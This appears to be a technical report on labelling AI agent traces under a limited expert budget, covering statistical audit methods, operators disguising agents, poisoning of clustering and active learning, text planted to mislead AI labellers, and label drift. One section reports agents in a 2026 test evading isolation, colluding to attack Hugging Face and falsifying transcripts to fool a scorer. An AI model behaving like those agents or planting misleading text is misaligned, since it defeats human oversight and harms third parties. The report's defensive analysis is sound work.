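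The table shows results with a 5% limit and a 5% chance of failure. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and an image classifier labelled the photographs.

| Task | Wrong if the model labels everything | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of news articles | 38% | 14% |
| Whether a text contains misinformation | 19% | 18% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 25% | 28% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 22% | 60% |

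The error stayed below 5% in at least 95% of the 1,000 repetitions of each task. Accepting every label with more than 90% confidence would have left 10% of the headlines mislabelled, but only 3% of the news articles.

Using two models can save more expert labels than using one if they are good at different cases. On the news articles, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. A system that learned which model to use for each article saved 42%, although it needed a small set of expert labels to learn from.

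None of these savings would bring the platform within its budget. Its experts would still have to read 488 to 1,043 of the 1,210 flagged traces, which would take 98 to 209 hours. For the first random sample alone, they would have to read at least 59 traces before the platform could accept any of the model's labels at a 5% limit, even if they found no wrong labels.

The method, called PAC labelling for short, treats experts as interchangeable. Learning to defer instead trains a system to predict whether a particular expert will do better than the model on a particular case. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) tried to do this with few examples of each expert's work. They simulated ten experts, each always right on eight of ten classes of photograph and always wrong on the other two. From 100 answers per expert, the system learned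 to predict how each expert would do on the remaining images, and used its confident predictions as extra training data. Together, the classifier and experts were about 89% accurate, compared with 76% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts alone. When each expert knew only two classes, deferring made the results worse.

Random mistakes in the expert's first answers can spread through those predictions. If the system has seen an expert label only two images of a class and one label was a mistake, half its evidence about that class is misleading. It may then wrongly predict how the expert would label every similar image, and train on those predictions. Ramgolam and colleagues call this sensitivity a key limitation, but they did not measure it, and their simulated experts never made mistakes on classes they knew. The method also needs the true labels of all the training images, which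 an overseer doesn't have for a new type of agent.

### When the model labels everything

An overseer who needs totals can let the model label every trace and use experts only to measure the model's bias, a method called prediction-powered inference. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) describes it for language models that label texts.

Suppose a model labels 18% of the platform's 10,000 traces as ones where the agent carried on after an error message. Experts label a random audit sample of 200 traces without seeing the model's labels. In nine traces the model's label is "yes" and the expert's is "no", and in three it is the reverse. The model therefore overstates the share by (9 − 3) ÷ 200, or 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 15%.

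The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*² ÷ *N* + *d*² ÷ *n*),

where *s*² is the variance of the model's labels over all *N* traces and *d*² is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the expert's in the *n* audited traces. Here *s*² is 0.148 and *d*² is 0.059, so the margin is 3.5 points. Without the model, the same 200 readings would give a margin of 4.9 points, and the experts would need about 410 readings to reduce it to 3.5. The model therefore halves the work. But the range of 11.5% to 18.5% still includes the original 18%, so this audit leaves some doubt about whether the model is biased at all.

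The correction changes the total without changing any individual label. The platform would know that about 1,500 traces have the property, but not which of the model's 1,800 positive labels are wrong.

The audit sample must be random, because errors aren't spread evenly. Suppose the model labels 2,000 traces with low confidence, overstating the share by 11 points, and 8,000 with high confidence, overstating it by 1 point. The overall bias is 3 points (0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1). If the experts read only low-confidence traces, the platform would subtract 11 points from the model's 18% and get 7%. If they read 100 of each kind and didn't weight the results by group size, it would subtract 6 points and get 12%.

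The overseer can correct this by weighting the differences. Each unsure trace had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and each sure trace had a 1 in 80 chance, so the overseer multiplies the differences in unsure traces by 20 and those in sure traces by 80. If the net errors are 11 and 1 respectively, the bias is (11 × 20 + 1 × 80) ÷ 10,000, which is 3 points again.

Active inference uses such weights to send experts more of the cases a model is likely to get wrong. Yin and colleagues, who build on earlier work by Zrnic and Candès, show that when every trace takes the same time to read, the chance of selecting a trace should be proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. For yes-or-no labels, if errors are 16 times as common among traces the model is unsure about as among those it is sure about, each trace in the first group should be four times as likely to be selected. Every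 trace must still have some chance of selection, because if experts never read the traces the model is sure about, no weighting can correct for the model's errors on them.

The platform could take part of its audit sample from traces its experts have already read. They read three random traces from each cluster of flagged traces, so each trace's chance of selection is known. They would need to add a random sample of the 8,790 traces that the novelty detector did not flag.

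### When the right type is not on the list

An AI labeller can have a low error rate and still miss every new type. If 300 of 10,000 traces were novel, and the labeller gave them all familiar labels but labelled the rest correctly, only 3% of its labels would be wrong. PAC labelling with a 5% error limit would allow this if the model was confident in its labels.

A model may well be confident about a case its instructions don't cover, because it can still give a plausible label. Halterman and Keith call this failing silently. A human annotator labelling news about protests might ask whether a labour strike counts, and so lead the researchers to improve the definition, but a model gives a label without asking. An AI labeller with a list of known agent types could likewise act as a closed-set classifier and choose the closest type even when none fits.

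A better model doesn't make up for incomplete labelling instructions. Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how peaceful protests affect voting, with instructions that didn't say whether violent events counted. They combined 10,000 model labels with 1,000 expert labels and repeated the simulation 250 times. A more accurate model gave more consistent estimates, but they were still biased. Using the expert labels to correct the estimates statistically didn't remove the bias either, because the experts had followed the same incomplete instructions.

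In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 traces using the same instructions and evidence as the AI judge, without seeing its verdicts. This is a fair way to measure agreement, but if the instructions omit a type, both the experts and the judge may miss it. An overseer who wants an audit to find new types should therefore let experts answer "none of these".

With that freedom, even a model that never reports a new type can be useful in an audit. In a random sample of 200 traces, the experts would find about six novel ones. This would correct the model's estimate from 0% to 3%, give or take 2.4 points, and the platform would know that the list was incomplete.

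*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a procedure for examining disagreements between the model and the expert. If the written rules clearly support one label, the other is an error. If the rules are incomplete or ambiguous, someone has to rewrite them. A new type of agent would usually appear as a gap in the rules, often as a group of similar traces that the model keeps giving the same familiar label.

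Clusters can help correct false confidence. Candès and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that is always wrong about one group but reports low uncertainty. They use a small set of expert labels to adjust the uncertainty scores group by group. For example, if a model reports 2% uncertainty for a cluster and experts find that four of ten labels are wrong, the overseer adds 38 percentage points, which would probably send the rest of the cluster to the experts. In the test on news articles, a simple version of this adjustment raised the share of labels saved from 13.7% to 16.7%. The adjustment can't help with a new type that is scattered over many clusters.

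*Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues, 2026) used the Dawid–Skene method to combine the labels of three to seven models. On four collections of images and videos, the combined labels were 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points more accurate than those from a majority vote. But the models may all mistake a new type of agent for the same familiar one, and their agreement would then only make the wrong label look more certain.

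Once an expert has described a new type, the platform can add the description to the model's instructions and have the model relabel the whole month's traces. The platform should test the new instructions first, because adding examples made the strongest judge worse in the Hodoscope experiment, and some traces may contain text meant to mislead an AI labeller.

The platform can also test beforehand whether its model will answer "none of these" when no label fits, by leaving out a known type as it would to test a novelty detector. It removes that type from the instructions, gives the model traces of it and counts how often the model answers "none of these". If the model usually picks another type, the platform shouldn't rely on it to report new ones. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the model may have learned about the omitted product in training, and it is less likely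 to have learned about a product that has only just appeared.

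## What happens when an agent or its operator tries to be mislabelled?

A second reader will often notice an odd action that an expert overlooked in a long trace, but won't help if an operator has arranged the trace to suggest the wrong type, because both readers see the same false evidence.

Suppose experts label honest traces correctly 80% of the time, and an operator makes a new agent behave so much like a familiar one that a competent reader will give it the familiar label. Each expert now gives the false label 80% of the time, and a majority of five gives it 94% of the time. The experts agree as often as they do on honest traces, so neither kappa nor the Dawid–Skene method would reveal the problem, and the overseer needs evidence that the operator doesn't control.

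Operators may have innocent reasons for hiding what their agents are. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a website that identifies a visiting agent's model could choose attacks known to work on that model, or show it misleading pages, so they treat identification as an attack and disguise as a defence against it. An overseer should record "hides its identity" separately from the agent's type, and shouldn't treat a disguise as proof of harm.

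The evidence comes from experiments with disguised browsing agents, security research on clustering and active learning, and one investigation of a real incident. Nobody appears to have tested how well operators can deliberately get a new type of agent mislabelled.

### Forms of deception

| Form | What the operator does | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Gives the agent another product's name or identifying strings | Recognition of known types |
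| Imitation | Makes the agent behave like a familiar type | Novelty detection and expert reading |
| Planted traces | Adds sessions that change how an algorithm groups or selects traces | Clusters and the choice of cases |
| Flooding | Sends a great many unfamiliar sessions | Experts' time |
| Text aimed at an AI labeller | Includes words that the model may treat as instructions | Summaries and AI labels |

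A false identity changes what an agent declares but not how it acts. If a visitor claims to be a person using Chrome but its pointer jumps from click to click, the overseer has reason to doubt the claim. Imitating another type's behaviour removes such contradictions, so it is harder to detect. Some agents resemble known types without trying, as Seed-2.0-Lite did in the tests of novelty detection.

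### Disguised browsing agents

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two simple disguises. The first added random delays between an agent's actions. Their classifier had relied mainly on timing, such as the average gap between clicks and how much the gaps varied, and its macro F1 fell sharply as the delays grew. When they retrained it on delayed traces, it recovered most of its performance on all four task sets. The retrained classifier relied more on how widely an agent's clicks were spread over the page, how often the agent clicked links and how much it used keys such as Enter and Tab.

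The second disguise was to give four models the same step-by-step procedure for finding a product on Amazon. The table shows macro F1 scores, and guessing would score about 0.25.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on ordinary prompts | Tested on the uniform prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Uniform prompt | Not reported | 0.955 |
| An equal mixture | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The uniform prompt changed the models' habits without making them alike, so a classifier trained on examples of the new habits could tell the models apart again. This disguise also depends on models following the prompt. A harness that enforces the same timing and click positions for every model might work better, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test one. Hiding the timing alone would probably not be enough, because in a separate test with three models, a classifier that used only the content of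 their actions scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

Lugoloobi and colleagues could retrain easily because they had run the agents themselves and knew which model had produced each trace. An overseer would have to find this out, and the disguise might mislead the experts who read the traces. The main experiments used 150 training traces per model for these shopping tasks, and a third of the training data was enough to come close to the best performance. If 50 traces per model were also enough for disguised agents, four models would require 200 expert readings, the entire budget in the invented example.

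An overseer can save expert time by running known products under likely disguises and using the results as labelled traces. Lugoloobi and colleagues spent $2,890 on paid models and took about three days to collect traces for all their tasks. The method works only for products the overseer can obtain and disguises it can guess. Training on a mixture is a sensible precaution, since it lowered the score on ordinary prompts by only about three points.

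Both tests measured whether a disguise confused a classifier that already knew all the candidate models. They did not show whether an agent could pass as a specific other type, or whether a novelty detector would flag the disguised traces. A crude disguise might draw attention to an agent, because a familiar product with strange pauses may look like a new type.

### Planted traces and misleading summaries

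Security researchers call planting data to distort what an algorithm learns "poisoning". In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and Wressnegger (2018) attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by behaviour. They assumed that the attacker could add chosen samples to the collection, and found that the results could be seriously compromised even if these made up a very small percentage of it. With some algorithms, a few samples that lie between two groups can make them merge. If this happened with agent traces, an expert might give both groups the same label.

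In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and exposed part of another user's conversation. They planted conversations in the system to extract a person's illness from its cluster summaries. They were studying privacy, not mislabelling, but the attack had to place the planted conversations in a chosen cluster and influence that cluster's summary, and either could mislead an expert who labels clusters.

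The attacker knew which models Clio used and its minimum cluster size. They also knew the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and could read the published summaries. In the main tests, the attacker planted 49 conversations, one fewer than the minimum cluster size.

| Models running Clio | Reached the right cluster, 1,000 conversations | Named the right disease, 1,000 conversations | Reached the right cluster, 100,000 conversations |
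|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama | 52% | 37% | 21% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 5% |

An attacker who guessed the disease without seeing any summaries was right 22% of the time. The attack was much less successful in the larger collection, even though the attacker there knew five symptoms instead of one. Planting 1,000 conversations instead of 49 made little difference to how often they reached the right cluster. A large collection therefore gives some protection, but the platform in the invented example clusters only its 1,210 flagged traces, close to the size where the attack worked best.

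Annamalai and colleagues also built a version that was harder to notice. They varied the wording so that a filter for exact duplicates would not catch the planted conversations, and made the resulting summary look like a harmless request for help with a research paper. The share of successful summaries that openly mentioned the person's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to 15% or less, depending on the model. An expert who read only such a summary would have no reason to doubt it. Annamalai and colleagues also found that a language model could not reliably check the summaries for leaks.

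The researchers never attacked the live system. They report that outside testers hired to audit Clio could not identify any users, but argue that the audit didn't consider outsiders who might plant conversations. For labelling, the main finding is that text in the data can distort the summary, and every later reader will see the same distortion.

Agent traces can contain such text too, because an agent may type anything into a form or search box. An overseer can limit the risk by using a script to extract facts, such as the number of pages visited or fields filled in, and giving the AI labeller those facts without the agent's own words. Leaving out those words also removes useful evidence, so experts should still be able to open the raw trace.

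### Attacks on the choice of cases

An operator can also exploit the rule that decides which traces experts read. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, uncertainty sampling helps an attacker because it often selects samples planted near the boundary between two types. In the attack the review describes, the planted samples do damage if the experts' labels for them are somewhat inaccurate.

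An attacker can corrupt a classifier even when its training labels are correct. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered inputs too slightly for annotators to notice, but enough to make the classifier unsure about them, so the selection rule was more likely to choose them for labelling. Training on these correctly labelled inputs taught the classifier to respond to a hidden pattern, which an attacker could later use to get a wrong label.

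Zhi and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets with three selection rules. Its highest success rate was 94%, with the attacker able to alter only 0.5% to 1% of the data, which would be 50 to 100 of the platform's 10,000 traces. The classifier still performed well on ordinary inputs, so its usual test scores would not reveal the attack. To make the classifier unsure, an attacker presumably needs a good idea of how it works.

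The 2019 review also describes a defence that pursues several aims of active learning at once and selects planted samples less often. The platform's experts already read mostly random members of each cluster. An operator can't make a trace more likely to be picked at random by changing its content, but can still send more traces.

### When a flood fills the queue

Suppose an operator sends the platform 2,000 extra sessions that the novelty detector flags but that don't interest the overseer. The flagged pool grows from 1,210 to 3,210 traces. The five new types account for 240 of these, so their share falls from 20% to 7.5%. The table shows what happens if the experts read 200 randomly chosen flagged traces.

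| | Without the flood | With the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Novel traces read, on average | 40 | 15 |
| Chance of meeting a type with 12 flagged traces | 89% | 54% |
| Chance of meeting the smallest type, with four | 51% | 23% |

Clustering can handle the flood of extra sessions if they are alike. They would form one large cluster, and the experts could read just three of them, in 36 minutes. Simple rewording may not keep the sessions out of the same cluster. The conversations that Annamalai and colleagues reworded were no longer exact duplicates, but many still ended up in the intended cluster.

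A varied flood is much harder to deal with. If the 2,000 sessions formed 67 extra clusters of about 30, reading three traces from each would use up the whole budget. The overseer could keep the number of clusters at 40, but the average cluster would then contain 80 traces. If one of these contained the smallest type's four traces, three random readings would find the type only 14% of the time, compared with about 35% in a cluster of 30.

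Dismissing a large, uniform cluster is also risky, because an operator could flood it with similar sessions to hide a few that matter. If four such sessions were in a cluster with the 2,000 others, an expert who read three sessions at random would have only a 0.6% chance of seeing one of them. Before dismissing the cluster, an expert should look at its most unusual members and at any session in which an agent made a payment or changed an account.

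### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how the three investigators worked and which parts of the record they could trust.

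The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Even at 12 minutes each, the transcripts would have taken 260 hours to read, and many were millions of tokens long. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. This took about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The way OpenAI selected transcripts greatly affected what the investigators learned. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, most of which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it had found by searching for every agent that had used the message board. Until they received this larger set, the investigators did not know that agents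 had falsified some records.

To check whether the larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the writer of each. It found the exact action for 93 messages and the probable writer of six more, but could not trace the last one. They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. Many transcripts also had small gaps, so the set contained only a little over 90% of the activity.

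The investigators classified behaviour by running 12 searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or deceiving people. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and random samples from the subcategories, and the investigators checked some of the results themselves.

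At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries, which an earlier search for deception had missed. The investigators think the true share is higher, because even the search designed to find tampering missed several cases that they found in other ways. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool an automated scorer, not people. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out more subtle falsification.

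The results also depended on how the investigators defined a category. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser definitions gave about 50%. The classifier that sorted messages by purpose confused two categories so often that the investigators merged them.

The AI readers were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its accounts did not make clear that an action was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. A model that had not taken part would not have had this conflict of interest, but it would still have read the same falsified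 entries.

### Defences

**Independent logs** protect a record from later changes. Some of the OpenAI agents edited log files, but a separate system had recorded the transcripts, so the edits did not change what investigators read. Separate logging did not stop agents from falsifying entries as the system recorded them, so an overseer also needs a second source to check the trace against, such as the message board Wijk and colleagues used. A platform could check an agent's account of a purchase against the platform's payment records.

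**Signed identity** makes it harder to impersonate a product. An agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature. An impersonator can copy the product's identifying string but can't produce its signature without the key. The signature doesn't show which model the product is running or what the user wants it to do. Only one of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index signed its requests, so an overseer can learn very little from a missing signature.

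**Limiting each source's share of the queue** reduces the effect of a simple flood. Suppose the 2,000 extra sessions all come from one account, and the overseer allows each account at most ten of the 200 readings. The other 190 readings would include about 38 novel traces, compared with 15 without the limit. However, an operator who spread the flood over 200 accounts, with ten sessions each, would never exceed the limit. The overseer could make this harder by treating accounts that share a payment card or network as one source. Limiting each source's share is safer than discarding clusters that come from too few accounts, because a new type may first appear in a single account.

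**Unpredictable audits** guard against operators who know how the overseer chooses cases. If experts read only flagged traces, an operator will try to stay below the novelty detector's threshold. The overseer should therefore audit a random sample of all traces, including those of signed and familiar agents, and choose the sample after the sessions have ended.

A small audit is much better at detecting frequent deception than rare deception. If experts read 80 of the platform's 8,790 unflagged traces, they have a 75% chance of reading at least one from an operator with 150 disguised sessions, but only a 13% chance if there are 15. If the operator sends 15 every month and the platform repeats the audit each time, the chance rises to about 81% over a year. Experts still have to recognise the deception, and a good imitation may fool a careful reader every time, so they should compare at least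 some of the audited traces with records that the operator can't alter.

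## How should time be divided between new types and old labels?

A label can become wrong without anybody making a mistake or hiding anything. Suppose an expert reads a shopping agent's sessions in May and correctly labels the agent "asks before paying". In June its developer switches to a new model, which pays without asking once the basket is full. A platform that still relies on the May label will admit an agent it meant to stop.

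A new harness or new instructions can have the same effect. The harness might let the agent use a saved card without opening the payment page where it used to stop, or the developer might add a line to its instructions allowing purchases under £50. A new harness can also make automatic labels less reliable. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifiers fell to about the level of guessing on a harness they hadn't been trained on.

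An agent's label goes out of date because it is used to predict future sessions. A label on a single trace describes a past session, so it stays correct unless the overseer redefines the category. But a classifier trained on old traces will keep applying their labels to new traces.

Nobody appears to have studied how often to re-check labels on AI agents. The closest evidence comes from malware detection, where researchers have tested repeated labelling under a fixed monthly budget.

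### Drift or a new type?

Drift is change over time in how agents of a known type behave. Both drift and a new type can produce unfamiliar traces, so a novelty detector's flag doesn't show which one caused it. The overseer can tell them apart by asking whether the change calls for different treatment. If the shopping agent now scrolls faster but still asks before paying, a platform concerned with payments can keep the label and add the new traces as examples. If the agent has stopped asking, it belongs to a different type, even if its product name hasn't changed.

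*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) makes a similar distinction for Windows malware. Its system learns one or more clusters for each known family and flags any program that lies outside them all. When at least ten flagged programs form a dense group, the system stores the group's average position as a reference point, which can represent either a new family or a new variety of an old one. The tests introduced changed families and new families separately, so the system never had to tell them apart, but on a platform an expert would have to.

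After training on eight families, the system flagged 84% of programs from eight unseen families and 32% of newer programs from the families it was trained on. Of the newer programs it didn't flag, only 6% got the wrong family name, but in one family, simda, the figure was 42% (104 of 245).

The system can also miss new families that overlap known ones. It flagged only 20% of programs from vobfus, a family that installs other malware, including two families in the training data. Vobfus formed a separate cluster only when Guldemir and colleagues retrained the system without those two families. A new agent that hands its browsing to a familiar agent might go unnoticed in the same way.

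### What a label record needs

To re-check a label, an expert needs to know what it was based on. The table shows an invented record for the shopping agent.

| Field | Entry | Use in a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Asks before paying (category definition 2) | Shows whether the definition has changed |
| Version | Product 3.2; model known, harness version unknown | Shows which releases the label covers |
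| Dates | Sessions from 4 to 18 May, labelled on 20 May | Limits the search for when a change began |
| Evidence | 12 random traces, with the step where the agent asked | Gives the expert something to compare |
| Confidence | 90%; two experts, working separately | Helps decide which labels to check first |
| Reason | The platform blocks agents that pay without asking | Shows which changes matter |
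| Next check | At the next release, or by 20 August | Stops the label from lasting indefinitely |

The reason is easy to leave out, but a later expert needs it to tell whether faster scrolling matters. The evidence field should say how the first expert chose the traces. If 12 randomly chosen traces all agree, up to 22% of the agent's sessions could still differ, but 12 hand-picked traces can't be used to set such a limit. The platform also has to keep the traces, not just summaries.

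When the date for the next check passes, the platform should mark the label "unconfirmed" instead of removing it. If an expert then finds a change, the dates and versions help the platform work out which later labels to correct.

### Malware labelling on a monthly budget

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on a year of apps and found that its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then retrained the classifier each month, simulating analysts who labelled 50 to 400 new apps monthly.

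Their selection rule scores each app by how badly the classifier's answer fits the most similar labelled apps. If the classifier classifies an app as harmless but many of those similar apps are malware, the app gets a high score and goes to an analyst. In one example, an app from a new family scored high, while two changed apps from a known family scored low because they were still close to other malware. The rule therefore used the analysts' time on the new family and left the changed apps to the classifier.

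The table shows the share of malware missed, compared with a simpler classifier that used uncertainty sampling.

| Labels a month | Apps from 2013–18: uncertainty sampling | Apps from 2013–18: new method | Apps from 2020–21: uncertainty sampling | Apps from 2020–21: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 15% | 49% | 28% |
| 100 | 15% | 14% | 43% | 27% |
| 200 | 14% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
| 400 | 13% | 8% | 35% | 21% |

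On the older apps, the new method reached an F1 of 0.89 with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method needed 400. Better selection explains only part of this improvement. With 200 labels a month, switching to the new classifier but keeping uncertainty sampling raised F1 from 0.885 to 0.915, and adding the new selection rule raised it to 0.927.

A classifier updated monthly can also miss a new type until the next update, even with a good rule for choosing which samples to label. In June 2014, both classifiers missed every sample of Mecor, a ransomware family. Chen and colleagues' rule selected some Mecor samples for labelling, and its classifier's F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling selected none, and its classifier's F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

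These classifiers started with about 30,000 labelled apps. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) assumed that only 20% of the starting data had labels, then allowed 50 to 250 more labels a month. They used half of these monthly labels on the programs closest to known harmless ones and half on those closest to known malware, although their abstract describes the selected programs as the most uncertain. When they chose the most distant programs instead, most were harmless and the classifier got worse.

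The baseline was Chen and colleagues' method with the same 20% of starting labels. Scores are the area under the precision–recall curve for unseen malware, averaged over the test months, and the best possible score is 1. Averaged across the budgets, SEED scored 40% higher than the baseline on a Windows collection and 14% higher on the 2019–21 Android apps, but slightly lower on the older Android apps. Each result is the average of only three runs. Increasing the budget from 50 to 250 labels a month raised SEED's score only from 0.79 to 0.81 on the Windows collection and from 0.84 to 0.88 on the newer Android apps.

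A model can also retrain on its own labels. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) does this monthly to reduce the need for expert labels. It accepts even fairly uncertain verdicts of "malware" but only the most confident verdicts of "harmless", because changed malware is usually mistaken for harmless software. Wrong labels can still enter the training data and reinforce the errors that produced them, which is called self-poisoning. If an AI labeller kept giving the shopping agent its May label and trained on it, the mistake would become harder to correct.

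### How many examples a new type needs

Guldemir and colleagues also tested how many labelled examples a new family needs. They repeatedly picked several unseen families, averaged the positions of a few labelled programs from each, and assigned other programs to the family with the nearest average.

| Labelled examples per family | Accuracy with five families | Accuracy with eight families |
|---|---|---|
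| 1 | 71% | 65% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 81% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 78% |

They consider about ten examples a practical compromise. Five examples look almost as good here, and the difference matters when each one takes 12 minutes to read. Ten for each of the five new types in the invented example would take 50 readings, although the smallest type has fewer than ten traces.

Ten examples don't solve the problem of overlap. After FARM stored a reference point for each new family, its average F1 was 0.85, but its F1 on vobfus was only 0.60. Retraining the whole system on at least 100 programs from each new family raised the average to 0.94 and its F1 on vobfus to 0.99. Only the platform's largest new type has at least 100 traces in a month.

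### What carries over to AI agents

Classifiers for AI agents probably follow the same general pattern. They will get worse if nobody updates them, and a modest number of well-chosen labels each month can slow the decline. New types that overlap known ones also caused problems in the tests on browsing agents.

These numbers don't apply to an overseer with many agent types. Chen and colleagues and Amalapuram and colleagues only needed to separate malware from harmless software, so a malicious app could change a great deal and keep the same label. With many types, there are more boundaries that a changing agent could cross. FARM is closer to the overseer's task because it sorts samples into families, but it has no monthly budget and its test families were all the same size.

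A malware sample is also a fixed file, which an analyst can examine again next year. An agent's session ends, and the same product may behave differently the next day. One release can change all its later sessions at once.

The simulated analysts in the Android studies also made no mistakes, because the studies treated later antivirus results as the truth. Antivirus results tend to improve as companies revise their verdicts, so Amalapuram and colleagues suggest waiting one to eleven months before reusing doubtful labels in training. But waiting won't improve a platform's labels unless somebody reads more traces.

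### How many readings a re-check takes

The purity calculation also applies here. If 10% of a type's traces have changed, reading 20 at random gives an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one changed trace.

| Random readings | Time | 50% changed | 10% changed | 5% changed | 1% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 hour | 97% | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 2 hours | Almost 100% | 65% | 40% | 10% |
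| 20 | 4 hours | Almost 100% | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 30 | 6 hours | Almost 100% | 96% | 79% | 26% |

If the expert recognises the change in only 80% of the traces that show it, the 88% chance of detecting it falls to 81%. An expert can also see changes that aren't there. If this happens in one ordinary trace in 20, the expert will report at least one change in 64% of 20-trace checks on a type that hasn't changed. After a single odd trace, the expert should therefore read more traces before anyone replaces the label.

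Suppose the platform's 9,700 familiar traces come from ten known types, with 970 traces each. Twenty readings per type would use all 200 readings and leave none for new types. But if nobody checked the old labels, a change in 10% of one known type's traces would leave 97 wrong labels each month, more than the 90 traces of the second-largest new type. If a release changed the whole product, 970 labels would be wrong, over three times the number of novel traces.

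A platform with ten types and time for 20 readings a month could read 20 traces of one type each month, returning to each type after ten months, or read two traces of every type each month. If a change affects half of a type's traces and persists, the platform would find it in five months on average by checking one type at a time, and in just under a month by reading two traces of every type. For a change in 10% of traces, the averages are 6.4 and 4.8 months. Spreading the readings out is therefore better for finding changes, although two traces give a poor estimate of how far a change has spread.

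### Schedules and triggers

| When to check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | Changes that nobody announced | Changes between checks, and rare changes in a small sample |
| After a new release | Large changes soon after they begin | Unannounced model changes, new instructions and users' own settings |
| After a detector alarm | Changes that make traces look unfamiliar | Changes that leave traces looking like those of a known type |

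Among the malware studies, Chen, Amalapuram and Alam and their colleagues update on a monthly schedule, while FARM uses a trigger, updating once enough programs have been flagged. Guldemir and colleagues point out that updating too often leaves too little data to learn from, while updating too rarely misses important changes. Nobody appears to have compared schedules with triggers on AI agents.

An alarm needs no expert time until it goes off. The platform's detector wrongly flags 10% of familiar traces, or about 97 a month for a type that produces 970 traces a month. If the type hasn't changed, the count will usually be between 78 and 116. If 10% of its traces change and the detector flags 80% of those, the count will rise to about 165. If the detector flags only 32% of them, as FARM did with changed malware, the count will be about 118, just above the usual range. A redesigned page can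 also set off the alarm.

Release notes also produce false alarms, because many releases change nothing that matters to the platform. Reading five traces is a reasonable first response, since it gives a 97% chance of seeing a change that affects half of all traces. The scheduled readings are still needed for changes that trigger neither kind of alarm.

The platform's first pass through its 40 clusters takes 120 readings, leaving 80. The experts could use 20 for scheduled checks, two for each known type, and reserve another 20 for four triggered checks of five readings each. The last 40 would allow five more readings in each of the eight promising clusters, instead of the seven planned earlier. If all eight readings in a cluster of 30 traces agreed, up to eight of the traces could still belong to other types, compared with six under the earlier plan. The experts would also have to give up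 the 24 readings set aside for searching near the rarest type, but in a month without new releases or alarms, they could use the 20 reserved readings for that search.
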